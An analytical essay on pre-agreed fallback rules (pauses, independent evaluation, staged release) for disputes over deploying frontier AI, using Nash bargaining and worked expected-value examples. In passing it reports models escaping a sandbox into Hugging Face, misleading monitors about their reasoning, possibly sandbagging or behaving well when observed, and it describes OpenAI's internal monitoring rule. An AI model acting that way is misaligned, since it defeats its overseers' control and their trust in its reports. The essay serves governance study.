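# Fallback options for disputes over whether a frontier AI system is safe enough to deploy

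## What the parties disagree about and who decides

Before a company releases a powerful AI system, people inside and outside the company have to judge whether it is safe enough, and they often disagree. A fallback is a course of action that they agree on in advance and that takes effect if they still disagree when the decision is due. They might agree to pause, to call in an independent evaluator, or to release the system to a small group first. Nobody appears to have published a complete scheme of this kind under one name, but its parts are found in bargaining theory, companies' own safety rules, outside proposals and the events of 2026.

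The disputes concern frontier AI systems, which are general-purpose systems at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the main developers. Deployment means putting a system to use, either externally, by giving outside users access (usually called a release), or internally, by the developer's own staff. Internal deployment can be extensive. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work (tasks that a model carries out over many steps on its own). The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

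Expected risk is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, summed over the harms considered. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people adds ten expected deaths to the sum.

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing severe risks and deciding what to do about them. Twelve companies published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A safety case is narrower. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on such arguments. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that matching the rigour of those industries would be hard because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

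### Five disagreements that look alike

The claim that a model is too dangerous to release can rest on any of five different beliefs, and evidence about one may have no bearing on another.

People may disagree about what the system can do. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical is the higher of two thresholds in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's main safety framework. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. Testing works best on questions like this. A working exploit proves that the capability exists,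 though a failed attempt may only mean that the testers did not draw it out. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time measurement of capability as a lower bound and allows for the possibility that a model deliberately underperforms.

Two people can agree on what a model can do and still disagree about how well its safeguards work. Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that while OpenAI was slowing Astra's release in August, Anthropic maintained that its own guardrails prevented misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intends. The companies were talking about different models, so both could have been right. Testing can settle much of this kind of disagreement. OpenAI lists measures such as the time it takes to patch a known jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's refusals) and the number of accounts that hired attackers can open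 without detection. But testers try only the attacks they think of. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this that sandboxing, which means isolating a model from other systems, is not enough by itself to contain highly capable models.

The parties may also disagree about how harm would come about. The *Preparedness Framework* separates harm by a malicious user from harm that a misaligned model causes by itself. Someone who worries mainly about malicious users will think that keeping the model inside the company removes much of the risk, but someone who worries about misalignment will not, since the company's own staff may give the model more access and more work than any customer would. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged catastrophic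 harm from misalignment to be less likely through external use than through internal use. Experiments can check single steps in a pathway to harm, such as whether a model can get out of a particular sandbox, but they cannot show that the list of pathways is complete. Anthropic separately claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, and that claim has to rest on judgement.

Parties can also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it doesn't specify a probability. Its documents also differ on how much harm counts. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers risks that include a model's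 contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Two colleagues who agree that a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of contributing to such an incident may still disagree about whether that risk is tolerable, and they can't resolve that disagreement by testing the model.

Finally, people disagree about what the benefits are worth. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names medicine, science and the reduction of poverty among the gains. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came to AI from biology in the hope of speeding up the search for treatments. A person who shares that hope will accept more risk for an earlier release than one who expects mainly faster office work. Testing can measure how well a model designs an experiment, but not how much it is worth to have the result a year sooner. Amodei also argues that the risk from AI is not fixed,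 because it depends on how developers build and test their systems. If so, the parties can discuss the conditions of a release as well as whether to allow it, since those conditions change the risk.

In practice the five beliefs come mixed together, so someone who really objects to the level of risk can keep asking for more capability tests indefinitely, even though no result will remove the objection.

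### Why shared evidence may not bring agreement

Informed people can see all the same evidence and still differ because they started from different probabilities. Take two reviewers who ask whether a model has a hidden dangerous tendency. Before any testing, one puts the probability at 1% and the other at 30%. A safe model always passes the test they choose, and a dangerous one passes it half the time. The model passes. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the test are

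odds before × (probability that a dangerous model passes ÷ probability that a safe model passes).

The first reviewer's estimate falls to about 0.5% and the second's to about 18%. With a better test, which a dangerous model passes only once in a hundred tries, the estimates would fall to about 0.01% and 0.4%. The second reviewer's odds remain about 42 times the first's in both cases, because the evidence multiplies both reviewers' odds by the same factor. Evidence can still end the practical dispute if it is strong enough to push both estimates below the level of risk the reviewers will tolerate, but weak evidence barely changes the dispute.

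The calculation also assumes that both reviewers agree on how often a dangerous model would pass. That is doubtful for models that may detect that they are being tested. In its August risk assessment, Anthropic lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than it believes. If the reviewers disagree about how often a dangerous model would pass, the same clean result could strongly reassure one and barely reassure the other.

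Catastrophes add a further difficulty because there is little or no record from which to estimate their frequency. Even if each release had a 9.5% chance of causing a disaster, thirty comparable releases would pass without one about one time in twenty. A record of thirty releases without a disaster would therefore be compatible with anything from a negligible risk to a very high one. Successive models also aren't really comparable, because each is more capable than the last, and Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

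Judgement has to fill the gap, as Anthropic's report illustrates. One of its main claims is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, the particular training processes used, and a direct assessment of the models' alignment. Each alone supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Readers of the report can reasonably combine the four into a stronger conclusion if they think the claims are largely independent, but they will give the combination much less credit if they suspect a common flaw, such as a model that behaves well whenever it detects that it is being observed.

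Even if the parties agreed on every probability, they would still differ in their values. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths has the same expected number of deaths as the certain loss of ten lives, and some people regard the two as equally bad. Others think the gamble is far worse, because a catastrophe on that scale can make institutions collapse, which ten separate deaths would not do. They may also care that most of the people exposed to the danger have no say in the decision and no share in the revenue.

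### Who takes part

Inside a company, safety staff run the evaluations and write up the results, executives decide, and the board oversees the executives. Outside evaluators see only part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose staff have access to some of the company's internal tools and models. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' scope was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.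 The two reviewers above, who share everything, are therefore an idealisation, since in most real disputes one side knows more than the other.

Governments take part in deployment decisions as lawmakers and sometimes more directly. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both call for documented risk assessments. In 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company would release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. The Information described this as part of a "new normal" for AI companies after the Trump administration's confrontation with Anthropic.

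Rival developers can affect the outcome even though they don't take part in the decision. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This reasoning is based on marginal risk, the risk that a company's own system adds to what other systems already create. A safety researcher who looks at total risk and an executive who looks at marginal risk can disagree about a release even if they agree on all the facts about the model.

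### How a release decision passes through the companies

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff run automated evaluations and compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from several departments. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study. A model that reaches the lower threshold, High, needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A Safeguards Report then covers each way harm could occur, the protection against it, and the risk that remains. Based on that report, the group can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions.

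The chief executive, or a person whom the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. The executives also appoint the members and chair of the safety advisers' group, and they can decide without its participation, since the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". If the advisers still disagree at the end of the process, the chief executive's decision stands unless the board reverses it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions.

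OpenAI now also separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The wording on the advisory group is looser in that document, which says determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. OpenAI was also rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* as of August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

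Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, provides for Risk Reports and external review of them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which analyses an earlier version, explains that each report covers both overall and marginal risk and gives Anthropic's reasons for continuing development and deployment. Anthropic can thus state that the risk from the industry as a whole is unacceptably high and proceed anyway. Under version 3.0, both the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects members of the board, had to approve any decision to proceed that rested partly on marginal risk. Anthropic has since changed how the reports are governed. Its August report also describes a review before internal deployment, which matters for a model like Model 2 that outside customers may never use.

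### The staff warnings of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. It cited more than two dozen sources, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous...* The sources described models that concealed how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and tests in which models had been difficult or at times impossible to control.

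Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports that some staff thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that staff also debated keeping future models for internal use only. Some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Because the sources were anonymous, it is unclear how many people held each view or how senior they were. The same reporting also gives an example of what could be lost by holding models back. A mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

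An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. According to Business Today, Anthropic had already delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen security. In the replies these outlets reported, neither company made a commitment about what would happen if staff and executives continued to disagree.

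## What counts as a pre-agreed fallback

If Anthropic or OpenAI had promised in November 2026 to pause whenever staff and executives could not agree about a model, most of the practical questions would still have been open. Nobody would have known whose objection counted, which work had to stop, or what would allow it to start again. A fallback that people can carry out has seven parts:

- a trigger, which is the event or finding that brings it into effect
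- a named person or group who may invoke it
- a statement of what stops or changes
- a statement of what may continue
- a time limit
- an exit condition, which is what someone must show, or how much time must pass, for the fallback to end
- a rule about who bears the cost

The list is a synthesis, and no published standard seems to set out all seven. In an invented example, a company's chief executive and its safety committee agree in March on a rule for a model due out in June. If most of the committee still objects on the release date, its chair can invoke the fallback in writing. The external release then waits, and only the safety and security teams keep access to the model, to continue testing it. If an outside team chosen in March fails to get past the safeguards in 200 hours of trying, the wait ends early and the full release goes ahead. Otherwise the wait ends after 45 days, when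 the company may release the model to 1,000 vetted customers but needs a new decision to release it to anyone else. The company pays for the outside team, and the product team's bonuses don't depend on the June date.

A vague trigger would turn the dispute about safety into a dispute about whether the fallback applies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes xAI's framework as saying that the company "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks are "material and unjustifiable". People who disagree about the risks will also disagree about whether they fit that description. If the rule names nobody who can invoke it, the objectors have to persuade the executive who already wants the release. But naming too many people would let any one employee stop any launch.

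The word "pause" is also ambiguous until someone lists the activities it covers. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a different pause, in which the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

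A fallback needs to specify which work may continue as well as what must stop, since a complete halt would also halt the tests that could settle the dispute. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work when it moved Astra workloads into more secure environments. But the exception has to be narrow, because a pause changes very little if the company counts everyday use by its engineers as testing.

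A temporary stop without a time limit can become a ban that nobody agreed to. But a developer can wait out a time limit without fixing anything, so the fallback also needs a separate exit condition. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company worked to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". OpenAI gave neither a date nor a measure of how much evidence would be enough, so an outsider could not later check whether the run had resumed too soon.

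Who pays for a fallback affects whether people use it. A product team that would lose its launch date and bonus has a reason to keep its doubts to itself, and an outside evaluator that has to fund its own tests will probably run fewer of them.

### The disagreement point

Bargaining theory explains why it helps to settle all this beforehand. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) models two people who can cooperate for mutual gain in more than one way. Each has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much that person wants it. Nash assigned zero to the outcome each person expects if they do not cooperate, now known as the disagreement point.

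Nash assumed that the two are rational and equally skilled at bargaining, that they never settle for an outcome when another would be better for both, and that removing options they would not have chosen makes no difference to their choice. It follows that they will choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If an agreement is worth u₁ and u₂ to them, and disagreement is worth d₁ and d₂, they maximise

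(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Suppose two people are dividing $100, each values money in proportion to its amount, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The product of their gains is largest when they split the money evenly. If the first person would instead receive $40 from elsewhere when the talks failed, the product becomes (x − 40) × (100 − x), where x is the first person's share, and it is largest when x is $70. The first person gets $20 more only because they would lose less if the talks failed.

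Nash's bargaining model fits a release dispute imperfectly. It assumes that neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent, but a company can release an AI system over its safety staff's objections and expose millions of people who took no part in the talks to its risks. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to situations involving threats, which is closer to the case here. The economists Esteban and Sakovics describe the disagreement point as the outcome of a presumably wasteful interaction that follows a failure to agree. In an AI company, that could mean resignations, leaks to the press and a hurried appeal to the board, followed by the release anyway.

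Wolters Kluwer's *From theory to practice* recounts that Roger Fisher and William Ury, in the first edition of *Getting to Yes* (1981), advised people to work out their "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", or BATNA, before talks begin. They called it the standard for measuring any proposed agreement. Each party has its own BATNA, whereas the disagreement point covers both parties. Sebenius, in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, points out that no deal is possible if either party prefers its own alternative to everything on offer. He also explains that a BATNA can itself be a negotiated agreement, contrary to a common misreading. A fallback is an alternative of this kind, which the parties negotiated earlier.

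A pre-agreed fallback would replace arrangements like the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which lets the chief executive overrule the safety advisers. If the two sides can't compromise, the advisers can give way, appeal to the board or resign, while an executive who wants to release the model can do so. CRInfo, a reference site on conflict resolution, warns that a negotiator with poor alternatives may end up accepting ever larger demands.

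Under the hypothetical rule, an executive who refused to compromise would face a wait of up to 45 days, so they might accept a two-week delay with extra tests. The advisers might accept the same deal because they would know that 1,000 customers could eventually get the model whatever they did. The two sides could still agree on anything they both preferred to the fallback. An indefinite pause would work less well as a fallback, because someone who opposed the release altogether would have nothing to gain by settling. A fallback affects the bargaining only if the parties expect someone to carry it out.

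### How a fallback differs from similar rules

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a company requires more protection. It can serve as a trigger, but it does not determine what happens when people disagree about whether a model has crossed it. Safeguards reduce risk whether or not anyone disagrees, and the dispute is often about whether they are adequate. A veto lets one party block a release indefinitely, whereas a fallback lets objectors start a process whose outcome they cannot choose.

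An emergency rollback withdraws or restricts a system after something goes wrong. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI does not attribute that halt to any rule written in advance.

The restrictions on Astra in August followed a written rule in the *Preparedness Framework*, which required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. But OpenAI's own finding about the model triggered the rule, which would have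 applied even if everyone in the company had agreed.

Rules of this type are called if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay development or deployment until they are ready. In Karnofsky's main example, the capability is guiding a malicious person with no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10%. The developer could then deploy the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice, and would have to store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could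 not do both should neither deploy nor keep the model.

Such a commitment can appeal to people who disagree about when, or whether, a dangerous capability will arrive. Someone who expects it soon will expect the protections soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect to pay for little more than some testing. But they will later have to agree on whether a particular model has the capability and whether the protections are good enough. Karnofsky acknowledges that probably nobody will ever be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. He suggests a buffer, so that the protections apply once tests show that the capability is near. That is sensible, but people can also disagree about what counts as "near", and a fallback is meant for such disagreements.

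*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* takes the idea further by imagining a commitment, written in 2020, to pause AI development if models showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have since done this or come close, so companies should pause as if they had made the commitment. This is awkward for anyone who would gladly have signed in 2020. But no company signed, and it is easy to choose a trigger after seeing what happened. The argument supports writing commitments early more than it supports treating an imaginary one as binding.

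### The burden of proof

Between 7 August and 1 September 2026, OpenAI had neither established nor ruled out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. On that evidence, a rule of "release unless shown dangerous" would have allowed a release, while a rule of "hold unless shown safe" would have blocked it. OpenAI leaned towards the second rule, since it treated its failure to rule out the capabilities as enough reason to tighten its controls.

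In the earlier example, after a clean result on the weaker test, one reviewer put the probability of a hidden dangerous tendency at about 0.5% and the other at about 18%. Suppose that "shown dangerous" means a probability of at least 90% and "shown safe" means at most 1%. The first reviewer would release the model under either rule. The second would release it if the rule were to release unless the model is shown dangerous, but hold it if the rule were to hold unless it is shown safe. So would anyone whose estimate fell between 1% and 90%. A fallback therefore has to specify whose judgement counts as well as what must be shown. The invented rule does this by counting the committee's votes and then relying on the outside team's 200 hours.

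There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on the developer. It controls the model and most of the evidence, and if a lack of evidence leads to release, it has less reason to look for trouble. The main objection is that no amount of testing can prove a model safe, so demanding proof could hold back every model and its benefits forever. A fixed standard, such as the 200 hours of failed attacks, removes much of that problem. Some people may still think the standard is too weak, which is a reason to debate it before a particular release depends on it.

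### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI published a small working example of "hold unless shown safe" that applies to its internal work on its models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which check the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

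If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to prove that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

| Part of a fallback | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A top-priority alert that staff cannot conclusively dismiss within 30 minutes |
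| Who may invoke it | The three teams that receive the alert, with no procedure for a split between them |
| What stops | The activity behind the alert |
| What may continue | No details |
| Time limit | 30 minutes for the check, none for the pause |
| Exit condition | No details |
| Who bears the cost | OpenAI pays for the monitoring, but does not say which team absorbs a delay |

The best part of the rule is that unresolved doubt is enough to trigger it, so the three teams don't have to agree that the model did anything wrong. This makes the rule closer to a fallback than a capability threshold is. The rule is also expensive to operate, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A spokesperson said this was a cost of internal research that customers would not pay, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost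 on its new AI safety monitoring*.

The rule is weaker on what happens next. The Next Web reports that a run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in time, but OpenAI says only that it expects the teams to pause. Staff have 30 minutes to clear an alert, and OpenAI aims to issue it within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up the activity, so a model could keep working for about an hour before anyone had to stop it. Once a run is paused, there is no agreed way to settle a dispute over whether to restart it.

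The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. It does not determine whether OpenAI may release a model.

### How complete the published frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the best evidence on companies' wider commitments. Six researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

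Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The scores were low partly because the standard was deliberately demanding, but a company that matched the best existing score on every criterion would still have reached 54%. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

One criterion comes close to measuring whether a company has a fallback. For full marks, the company had to commit to pausing development or deployment whenever it could not show that it had the required controls, and to staying paused until it could. It also had to explain how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable and how it would withdraw a model already in use.

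| Company | Score for its pause policy |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | 50% |
| Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft, NVIDIA | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% |

Even the top four had large gaps. OpenAI committed to halting development at its Critical threshold, but its commitment did not cover withdrawing a deployed model. Meta's commitment applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not cover a dangerous model if other models could do the same thing. Anthropic's commitments were firmer on training than on deployment.

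These scores probably overstate how well the frameworks would work as fallbacks, since a company could get full marks on this criterion without setting a time limit or deciding who pays. Most companies scored higher for describing how they decide whether to proceed, with ten of the twelve getting at least 50%. None scored above 10% for measurable standards that safeguards must meet before deployment, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Without such standards, outsiders have little basis for judging whether a pause should begin or end.

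The study measured what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Some of the documents have also changed. Under Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, as quoted in the Carnegie Endowment piece, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development" or add other measures if protections were not ready. The 10% score is for a later version. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025. In version 3, from February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. OpenAI plans to rewrite its *Preparedness Framework* to bring its new safeguards together across training and deployment.

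## What each fallback is worth to each party

A party to a release dispute needs to know what each fallback is worth to them compared with what they would get without it. Here is an example with invented numbers.

A developer wants to release a system, and an outside evaluator objects. They agree that releasing it would bring a benefit of 100 and, if it is dangerous, would also cause a harm of 10,000. They disagree only about the chance that it is dangerous, which the developer puts at 0.2% and the evaluator at 3%. Besides releasing the system or holding it back, they could send it to another team for an independent evaluation or release it in stages.

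Releasing now is worth the benefit minus the expected harm. For the developer that is 100 − 0.002 × 10,000 = +80, and for the evaluator it is 100 − 0.03 × 10,000 = −200. Holding back is worth 0 to both. Releasing breaks even at a 1% chance of danger, which is above the developer's estimate of 0.2% and below the evaluator's estimate of 3%.

The independent evaluation costs 10, whatever the result. It blocks 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, and the developer releases the system only if it passes. Releasing a safe system is worth 100, releasing a dangerous one is worth 100 − 10,000 = −9,900, and a blocked system is worth 0.

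| Independent evaluation | Developer | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and passes | 0.998 × 0.9 × 100 = 89.82 | 0.97 × 0.9 × 100 = 87.30 |
| Dangerous and passes | 0.002 × 0.2 × (−9,900) = −3.96 | 0.03 × 0.2 × (−9,900) = −59.40 |
| Cost | −10 | −10 |
| Total | about +76 | about +18 |

A staged release of a safe system is worth only 90 because most customers have to wait. If the system is dangerous, the first stage brings a benefit of 30 and a harm of 1,000, for a net −970. The developer notices the danger 70% of the time and stops. In the other 30%, it goes ahead with the full release, which adds a benefit of 60 and a harm of 9,000. A staged release of a dangerous system is worth −970 + 0.3 × (60 − 9,000) = −3,652 on average.

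| Staged release | Developer | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.998 × 90 = 89.82 | 0.97 × 90 = 87.30 |
| Dangerous | 0.002 × (−3,652) = −7.30 | 0.03 × (−3,652) = −109.56 |
| Total | about +83 | about −22 |

### The effect of the disagreement point

Suppose the developer and the evaluator are choosing a fallback in advance, and the developer must hold the system back if they fail to choose one. Each then compares every option with holding the system back, which is worth 0 to both. Both accept the independent evaluation, at +76 and +18. The evaluator refuses the staged release, although the developer likes it best.

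If the developer may instead release the system when the two fail to agree, the developer compares every option with +80 and the evaluator compares every option with −200. Both then accept the staged release, but the developer refuses the evaluation because +76 is less than the +80 it would get without an agreement. The evaluator accepts a plan they consider worse than no release because failing to agree would be worse still. An outsider who saw both signatures could easily conclude that both parties thought the plan was safe.

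The developer only narrowly refuses. If a government paid for the evaluation, its value to the developer would rise to about +86 and the developer would accept. Cutting the rate at which the test wrongly blocks a safe system from 10% to 7% would add only about 3, so with these numbers, who pays for the test matters more to the developer than that error rate.

### A rival that releases anyway

Holding a system back is worth 0 only if nobody else releases one like it. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that a rival releases a similar system if this one is held back, and that the rival's system is dangerous exactly when this one is. Holding back is then worth −0.5 × 0.002 × 10,000 = −10 to the developer and −0.5 × 0.03 × 10,000 = −150 to the evaluator.

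The evaluation also loses value, because the rival may release its own dangerous system after the test blocks the developer's. The test catches a dangerous system 80% of the time, and the rival releases its own in half of those cases, which adds an expected harm of 8 for the developer and 120 for the evaluator. If the rival does the same after a staged release stops early, the added expected harm is 7 for the developer and 105 for the evaluator.

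| Option | Developer | Evaluator | Developer, with rival | Evaluator, with rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +80 | −200 | +80 | −200 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | −10 | −150 |
| Independent evaluation | +76 | +18 | +68 | −102 |
| Staged release | +83 | −22 | +76 | −127 |

A leaky pause therefore loses most of its value for the party that fears the system most. The rival also changes which deals are possible. If the system is held back when the parties fail to agree, the evaluator now prefers even the staged release to a pause that protects so little. If it is released instead, the developer refuses both fallbacks, so no deal is possible.

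These figures include the harm the rival causes but not the benefit of its product. For someone who values that benefit equally whoever supplies it, holding back is worth 50 more. The figures also assume that the rival ignores the evaluation's findings. If the developer shared the findings and the rival heeded them, the evaluation would again be worth +76 and +18. A pause that produces no findings doesn't give the rival this reason to stop.

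### Choosing among acceptable deals

When both parties would accept several options, Nash's solution is to choose the one with the largest product of their gains over the disagreement point. Without the rival, and with holding back as the disagreement point, that is the independent evaluation, with a product of 75.86 × 17.90, or about 1,358. With release as the disagreement point, it is the staged release, where the developer gains only 2.5 and the evaluator about 178. Nash also allowed the parties to agree on a lottery, such as a coin toss between two options, but no lottery gives a larger product here.

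The result changes if the parties can pay each other. If each also values money in proportion to its amount, Nash's solution is to choose the option with the largest total value and then make payments until both have gained equally. In the example, that option is always the evaluation, with a total of about 94, compared with 60 for the staged release. The disagreement point then affects only the payments. If failure to agree means holding back, the developer pays the evaluator about 29. If it means release, the evaluator pays the developer about 111. Neither payment is realistic, since an evaluator paid by the developer would no longer be independent, and few evaluators could afford to pay the developer that much. Without such payments, the parties can end up with the option that has the lower total value.

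Attitudes to risk also affect the outcome, because a bargainer who dreads a breakdown settles for less. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives the example of a country negotiating with the European Union over the tariff it may keep on European goods as it joins. If both sides are neutral about risk, Nash's solution is a tariff halfway along the possible range. If the country becomes more averse to risk, the tariff falls to a third of the range, which favours the Union. It would be rash to apply this result directly to a safety dispute, because a tariff is certain once agreed, while releasing an AI system is a gamble even after the parties agree. But it is a reason to doubt that the most worried party will get the most protection.

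### The value of information

The value of information is the expected value of the best decision after seeing a test result, minus the expected value of the best decision without it. Calculating it for the independent evaluation requires working out what each party would believe after each possible result.

| Chance of danger | Developer | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.2% | 3% |
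| If the system passes | 0.04% | 0.7% |
| If the test blocks it | 1.6% | 20% |

The two still disagree after the test, and their odds of danger differ by about the same factor as before. But both estimates are below the 1% break-even point if the system passes and above it if the system fails. Each party would therefore want to act on the result, even without having promised to. Evaluation works best as a fallback in this case, because the parties agree on what to do while still disagreeing about how likely danger is.

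Before subtracting the cost of the evaluation, the developer's payoff with it is 85.86, compared with 80 from releasing immediately, so the information is worth about 6 to the developer. It is worth about 28 to the evaluator, who would otherwise have held the system back for a payoff of 0. If the evaluation cost 10, only the evaluator would pay for it. Even a perfect test would be worth only 19.8 to the developer, compared with 97 to the evaluator. A confident developer will therefore tend to spend less on testing than its critics want, however honest it is.

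Information that cannot change a decision is worth nothing. If the executives would release the system whatever the evaluation found, commissioning it would only cost both parties 10. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) makes the same argument about a firm that evaluated its deployed agents, saying that an evaluation has value only if repairs depend on its result. The firm received findings every two weeks for five months but changed its production system only three times. It was probably limited by its capacity to make repairs, although the record would look the same if it had chosen to bundle many changes into a few updates.

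A weak test can be worthless even to someone who is willing to act on it. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a benchmark of 520 prompts used to distinguish a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts from one that does so once in 2,000. If no harmful answer appears, the odds that the model is the worse one fall by less than a quarter. Suppose the dangerous and safe systems in the example differed only in these rates. A perfect score would lower the evaluator's estimate from 3% to about 2.3%, which is still above 1%, so the evaluator would not agree to release whatever the result. The developer would need to see three harmful answers to change its mind.

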